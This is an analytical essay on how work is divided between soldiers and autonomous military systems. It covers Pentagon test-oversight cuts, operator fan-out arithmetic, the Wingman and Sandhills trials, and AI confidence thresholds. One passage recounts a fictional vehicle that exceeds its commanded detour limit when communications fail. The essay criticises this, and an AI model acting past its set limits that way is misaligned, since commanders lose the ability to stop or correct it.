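The case for the cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, is stronger than some critics allow. The services run the tests themselves and write the first evaluations. A former senior official told Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that a smaller office was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*,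 Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office useful but burdensome. He said that its scope had grown over the years and that "scaling it back might make some sense". GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director wrote that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and independent evaluations.

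Opponents reply that people who build or buy a weapon shouldn't be the only ones to judge it. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon buying under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, because Congress and the press read its reports. Greg Zacharias, its former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". That prediction was too confident, but GAO did find damage. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

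GAO relied heavily on interviews with people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and nobody has yet shown that the cuts caused testers to miss a particular fault. That would be hard to show so soon, since a fault the office missed would be unknown until a crew ran into it. The Army's own tests of the Patriot found that its computer misclassified aircraft, but the Army did too little about it, so the services' ability to run tests offers little reassurance. The Pentagon's chief tester later warned that Patriot crews needed more expertise than the training standard provided, but training changed little, so independent reports aren't always enough either.

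For newer systems, the larger gap may be the work that the test office never sees. The Pentagon develops many prototypes and quickly fielded weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, states that only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the test office's list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. In December 2025, GAO had found that the rules for the Pentagon's biggest types of programme largely did not involve testers early, and by August 2026 the department had not carried out any of GAO's 13 recommendations. Testers who join late are unlikely to know what operators of the previous version complained about.

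The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website. A Pentagon official justified this by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics see an attempt to avoid scrutiny of record spending. The concern about adversaries is plausible, but it better supports editing future reports than hiding old ones, which anyone could have copied years ago. Operators with a Pentagon identity card can still read the reports, but engineers at a small drone company, who could learn from other companies' failures, often can't.

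## Changing how operators and machines share the work

Better software doesn't help much if the operator's job is still impossible. A supply robot's new obstacle detector may pass all 299 of its trials, but a soldier who has to watch six robots at once will still miss some of its mistakes. When operators report this kind of problem, designers need to change how the work is divided between operators and machines.

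### What different reports argue for

| What operators report | Change to consider | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did something irreversible before anyone could stop it | Add a decision point where a person must approve | Operators approve everything out of habit |
| Operators approve every request at once, with nothing to check it against | Remove the decision point or give them better information | Nobody catches the rare mistake |
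| Crews change the same setting before every mission | Change the default mode | The new default suits only the crews who complained |
| The machine's behaviour surprises people | Change what it displays or explains | Operators have more to read when time is short |
| Operators always take over in the same conditions | Let autonomy vary with conditions | Operators lose track of which mode is on |
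| One crew member is overloaded and another is idle | Change crew size or roles | A quiet exercise hides how busy the job gets in combat |

The first two rows can lead designers to make opposite changes. The Army moved Patriot towards more operator control after the 2003 shootdowns, but an extra approval helps only if the operator can tell a good request from a bad one. A unit can test this by slipping some wrong requests into an exercise. If operators reject only one in 20, the approval step adds delay but very little safety.

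Designers can also give a machine partial control. Jalaeian and colleagues rank how forcefully a machine can intervene, from doing nothing, through displaying, highlighting, recommending, interrupting and blocking the user's work, to taking over. The supply robot that reversed by itself took over, which is the most forceful option. It could instead have recommended reversing, or just highlighted the obstacle and waited. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to choose the least forceful intervention they can, because a forceful but wrong suggestion can make people perform much worse. They refined their advice with 21 practitioners but have not yet tested whether it leads to better systems.

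Varying autonomy with conditions is attractive because it uses automation where it works well. The robot could drive itself on clear tracks and need the operator's approval before each move in dust. But it has to detect the dust, and Jalaeian and colleagues warn that automation can't reliably detect when its model of the world is wrong. A vehicle with mud on its sensors might falsely detect obstacles on a clear road. The operator therefore needs to be able to change the mode too, and the display should always show which mode is on and what would make it change.

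### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Reports of overloaded operators are easier to act on with an estimate of how many machines one person can handle, a number that engineers call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, including time spent thinking. The formula is:

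fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose supply robots follow a planned route by themselves and need help at obstacles they can't pass. In trials, each robot drives for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, is (300 + 60) / 60 = 6. Then reports arrive from a ruined town, where the robots get stuck after only 90 seconds and still need 60 seconds of help. Fan-out falls to (90 + 60) / 60 = 2.5. Each operator can now supervise only two robots, so a unit with six robots needs three operators instead of one.

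To restore the old figure by making help quicker, the designers would have to cut interaction time from 60 seconds to 18. They could instead let one command cover several robots, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) recommends for military swarms. If a 60-second command sets three robots going, the operator spends 20 seconds per robot, and fan-out in the town rises to (90 + 20) / 20 = 5.5. This works only if the three robots need the same command at the same time, so it wouldn't help with robots stuck behind different piles of rubble.

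Even when both times are right, the formula gives an upper limit, not a sensible workload. If six robots each run alone for 300 seconds and then need 60 seconds of help, the operator has no spare time and can keep up only if the robots ask for help strictly in turn. In practice, two will often get stuck at the same time. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around those averages and the operator helps one robot at a time.

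| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 23 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 39 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 85 seconds |

An 85-second wait may not matter for a robot carrying water, but it could be fatal for a vehicle that has stopped under fire. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, estimates from tests with a single robot that ten robots would occupy one person for only 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But it warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

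Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to watch, and remembering takes longer when their situations differ. The formula also doesn't account for whether the task has room for more robots. For example, if a minefield has only one cleared lane, a seventh truck has to wait in line with the others.

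A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which several operators shared a group of robots, suggested that people may be more effective when they work below full capacity. A programme office that calculates that one operator can handle six robots (a fan-out of six) should therefore probably start with three or four, and raise the number only if operators still perform well.

### The breaching experiments at Fort Bragg

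The Army's Project Sandhills 2.0 experiments, held at Fort Bragg from 17 to 28 August 2026 under the 20th Engineer Brigade, would have been a good place to measure these times. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) reports that soldiers drew digital routes and sent autonomous pickup trucks along them to breach obstacles. One truck brought up an explosive line charge to clear the obstacles. Another carried a shotgun turret that tracked drones by sound and sight but needed a person's authorisation to fire.

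In this division of work, people plan the route and approve the shots, and machines do the driving and tracking. The case for it is strong because engineers who breach obstacles on foot are very exposed, but evidence that it works is still limited. Allums reports that the turret shot down drones "within seconds", and Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) describes it destroying two targets in flight. Neither account gives the number of attempts, how often soldiers took over from a truck, or how many trucks each soldier supervised. The turret's speed may also leave the soldier who approves its shots little time to check them.

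The director of the Army's Joint Innovation Outpost told Axios that the Army was running the experiments with soldiers, vendors and acquisition staff on site, so a soldier's complaint could reach people able to change the requirement and people able to change the code. *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project* (Hernandez, 2026) describes an earlier round in June that concentrated on the data links between soldiers and machines. In July the Army chose four companies to build breaching prototypes, and Oliverio reports that an assessment with a unit is due in early 2027. If that assessment records neglect time, interaction time and every takeover, the Army can base crew sizes on measurements.

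### What crews asked for in the Wingman trial

An older Army trial was reported in much more detail. Wingman was an uncrewed Humvee with a remotely controlled gun. A crew of five operated it from a second Humvee: a commander, a gunner, a driver for the robot, a scout who measured distances to targets with a laser, and a driver for the crew's own vehicle. The robot could follow a series of points its driver had marked on a map. Its targeting software could detect possible targets, track one the gunner had selected and keep the gun on it. The commander had to authorise each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger.

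*US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, by Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), reports that one Army crew and one Marine crew were the first troops to operate the Wingman system. They spent four days with it at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Each crew had four soldiers or marines, plus an engineer who drove the crew's vehicle. They trained in a classroom and a simulator, then made practice runs without ammunition, with blanks and with live rounds. Each run had seven engagements worth up to 100 points apiece. The table gives the total score, with the number of engagements passed in brackets.

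| Run | Army crew | Marine crew |
|---|---|---|
| First run without ammunition, 22 October | 519 (4) | 477 (3) |
| First live run, 23 October | 306 (3) | 178 (2) |
| Run with blanks, 24 October | 655 (7) | 543 (5) |
| Last run without ammunition, 25 October | 677 (7) | 579 (6) |
| Last live run, 25 October | 563 (4) | 327 (2) |

Both crews improved with practice but did much worse with live ammunition. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because in the other runs the commander judged when a target had been hit. The equipment was also unreliable. Of the 32 problems that Schaefer and colleagues list from recordings of the runs, 24 were technical errors, such as misfires, frozen video and a gun that jumped as the gunner pulled the trigger. The crews' comments are more useful than the scores for judging how best to divide the work, because the study had only two crews and didn't compare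 different divisions.

The robot's driver often had too little to do, but the job could suddenly become demanding. The Marine crew's driver twice lost the connection to the robot in the middle of a run, and on the last day nearly reversed it into a safety vehicle. The driver's idle time is a reason to add another task or a second vehicle, and the fan-out formula might well support that, but a designer who looked only at the average workload would miss the demanding moments.

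Crews also suggested letting the scout label targets as friendly or hostile, because the commander had to go through several menus to do it. This would save time in a fight, but it would also make the scout responsible for a judgement that can get friendly troops killed. The commander would still authorise the shot, but might do so partly because of the scout's label. A careful design would show the commander who applied the label and let the commander change it easily.

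One complaint revealed that crews routinely disarmed the gun after every engagement, which the engineers had not considered. If the gunner then pressed the grip switch, the software, as designed, put the gun into a "surveillance mode" that raised the barrel and made the gunner's picture jump. Engineers turned this mode off on the vehicle, which was much better than training crews to leave a loaded gun armed.

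The most popular request was for automatic aiming, which would swing the gun towards a target that the scout had marked. Crews had used it in the simulator and expected it to improve their results greatly. On the real vehicle, a fault in measuring elevation made it inaccurate. The engineers did not recommend using it, and the gunners had to aim by remote control for the whole trial.

### How sure an AI should be before a soldier acts

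Designers can also ask soldiers where the machine's authority should end. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected answers online and at Army exercises from December 2023 to September 2024. In one questionnaire, 22 respondents stated how confident an AI would have to be in its output before they acted on it. They answered separately for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at different stages from finding a target to attacking it. Another ten people answered similar questions under two rules of engagement: "weapons tight", when troops may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and "weapons free", when they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly.

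Respondents wanted at least 60 per cent confidence, and 70 to 80 per cent on average. In a separate free-text questionnaire completed by 88 people, some asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some for no risk of friendly fire. Views on autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting the AI identify and attack targets by itself.

A confidence threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrong action is compared with a failure to act. Somebody who acts at 80 per cent confidence accepts one wrong action for every four right ones at that level, which implies that they consider a wrong action at most four times as bad as a failure to act. At 70 per cent the ratio is about 2.3, and at 90 per cent it is nine. A ratio of four seems far too low for killing a friendly soldier but may be reasonable for pointing a camera. Designers should therefore set a different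 threshold for each action instead of using the average answer for all of them.

The confidence figure on a soldier's screen also has to match how often the AI is right. Suppose engineers find 200 cases in the logs where an AI reported 80 per cent confidence. About 160 of those answers should have been right. If only 120 were, soldiers who required 80 per cent confidence before acting were relying on answers that were right 60 per cent of the time. Field reports can reveal this error, because operators and later investigations often establish what the target was.

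Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered, and they admit that some of their questions were hard to read. They also want future questions to follow hands-on use of a particular system, so that soldiers don't have to speculate. That seems right, because someone who has never seen an AI make a confident mistake can only guess how much confidence is enough.

### When operators' preferences mislead

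Schaefer and colleagues call the crews' feedback "invaluable" because it came from experienced troops and not from engineers. The disarming habit supports their view, since no engineer on the project had predicted it.

But people often prefer what they already know. In Army research that Mezzacappa presented in 2025, soldiers favoured joysticks and game-style controllers, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. The Wingman crews asked for buttons laid out as in current video games. People do make fewer mistakes at first with familiar controls. The soldiers may also be right about voice commands, but a test in battlefield noise would be better evidence than a survey.

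Operators can also trust a machine too much because it has worked so far, as the Patriot crews did. If automatic aiming is right for 95 targets out of 100, a crew's opinion will mostly reflect those 95, and a crew that has practised on only ten may never have seen it fail. The Wingman crews had used automatic aiming only in a simulator, where the elevation fault did not affect it. They were probably right that accurate automatic aiming would help them, but they had no way of knowing that it wasn't accurate yet.

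Operators can also make the opposite error of trusting a machine too little, which can look like expertise. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. This gave much longer times than they saw with real users, who stepped in early. Sometimes the users didn't trust a robot to get round a small obstacle, and at other times they had seen that it was heading into a dead end and redirected it. Counting interventions doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Designers who wanted to raise fan-out would try to reduce the first kind of intervention, but it would be a mistake to discourage the second.

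Crews' preferences therefore need to be checked against their performance. The fairest way is to have the same crews work under both arrangements, with half starting on each, and to include cases where the machine is wrong. Testers can then compare the crews' speed, hits, missed errors and workload with their stated preferences. Mezzacappa's laboratory has used a similar mix of measures for three crew layouts: the crews' own evaluations, their performance in scenarios and a workload questionnaire.

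If performance and preference disagree, performance should usually decide, particularly where a mistake could kill someone. Designers still can't ignore preference, because crews may switch off a function they dislike after the trial and lose its benefit in the field. Designers may have to change how the function looks, or let crews practise with it for longer, before it works as well in the field as it did in the trial.

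### Co-learning

Some researchers want the division of work to keep changing as people and machines get used to each other. In what they call co-learning, the operator learns how the machine behaves while the machine learns from the operator. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) reviews 77 studies of it, mostly outside the military.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a military version, in which an AI gains authority as trust and shared understanding grow and loses it as conditions become uncertain. The rule is:

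change in authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

They tested the model on an invented case, in which a planner and an AI weigh the expected harm to civilians from a cyberattack on a city's air defences. Trust starts at 0.40 with a weight of 0.45, shared awareness at 0.25 with a weight of 0.35, and uncertainty at 0.35 with a weight of 0.25. Uncertainty is subtracted from the other two, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. Later in the simulated hour, trust collapses and the AI loses its authority. The balance between military advantage and civilian harm is acceptable for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, change or abandon the attack.

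Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but they used no human participants and chose the numbers themselves. The AI lost authority because the equations were written that way. One equation also seems to have a sign reversed. As printed, it makes the operator's workload fall faster when more of the work is manual, although the text describes autonomy as reducing the load. The model is a useful list of factors that affect each other, but it isn't yet evidence for how much authority to give a real system.

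Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment in which people worked with a robot on a search-and-rescue task designed to encourage co-learning. The participants came to understand the robot better, but this did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Co-learning also poses a practical problem for armed forces, because a robot that has adapted to one sergeant may behave oddly for the next, and testers can't easily approve a machine that is different in every platoon. It would be safer to feed operators' corrections into a common version that engineers retest before release.

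### Meaningful human command

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns "meaningful human control", which requires a person to understand what a system is doing and be able to intervene in time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard gives up much of the benefit of autonomy and cannot be met when the radio link fails. It proposes treating the machine more like a subordinate. A commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to do the job. Western armies already lead people in roughly this way and call it mission command.

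Their best argument is that an operator who can't reach a machine by radio can't control it, however good the display is. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story. A commander sends an autonomous vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, and orders it to stay hidden and to report if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message finally arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

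A good human driver would probably have done the same, but the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. An enemy can create such moments by jamming the link. The order should have covered this case, for example by allowing a longer detour without contact but no change of destination. For a weapon, the safer rule would often be to stop. No one has tested the concept with a real vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues accept that designers and military users would have to work closely together, and that it would take a lot of realistic training.

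They also describe a problem that affects field reports. Suppose a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training has made it favour a familiar signal. Soldiers may decide that it has become fond of the sergeant. They would tell this as a funny story and might never report it as a fault.

### Training, procedure and responsibility

Crews have to learn a new division of work before it can take effect. In the Wingman trial, crews learned in the simulator to use automatic aiming, which they then couldn't use on the vehicle. Engineers had also updated the simulator's software several times that month, most recently three days before training began. At first, a badly configured display stopped the gunner from selecting targets. The team has since asked for software changes to end earlier, to leave time to test the simulator before crews arrive.

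Training has to cover the machine's failures as well as its normal work. The Wingman crews asked to practise what to do when the robot lost contact, because the display showed only that communications were down. Engineers planned to reword the message so that crews would know to wait for the system to reconnect. They also decided to train the whole crew together whenever possible, even for lessons about one person's job. This should help when roles change, since a scout who is about to take over labelling targets needs to know how the commander uses the labels.

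Procedures and staffing have to change when the software does. If fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, has dropped to 2.5 in towns, the unit needs a written limit of two robots per operator there and enough trained operators to keep to it. Somebody also has to withdraw the old instructions, because a crew with last year's card may wait for a permission request that the new software no longer sends.

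Responsibility for an accident should depend on how the work was divided. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that overloaded people can be "held responsible for automated actions they cannot possibly control". If a commander exceeds the limit on robots per operator by giving one soldier six in a town, and one of them hits somebody, the soldier may have been helping another robot at the time. The commander should answer for that. If the limit itself was wrong, responsibility may lie with whoever approved it, depending on what reports they had seen. Investigators can determine who was responsible only if the record of each event includes how many machines the operator was supervising, which decisions the operator was supposed to make, and how much time there was to make them.
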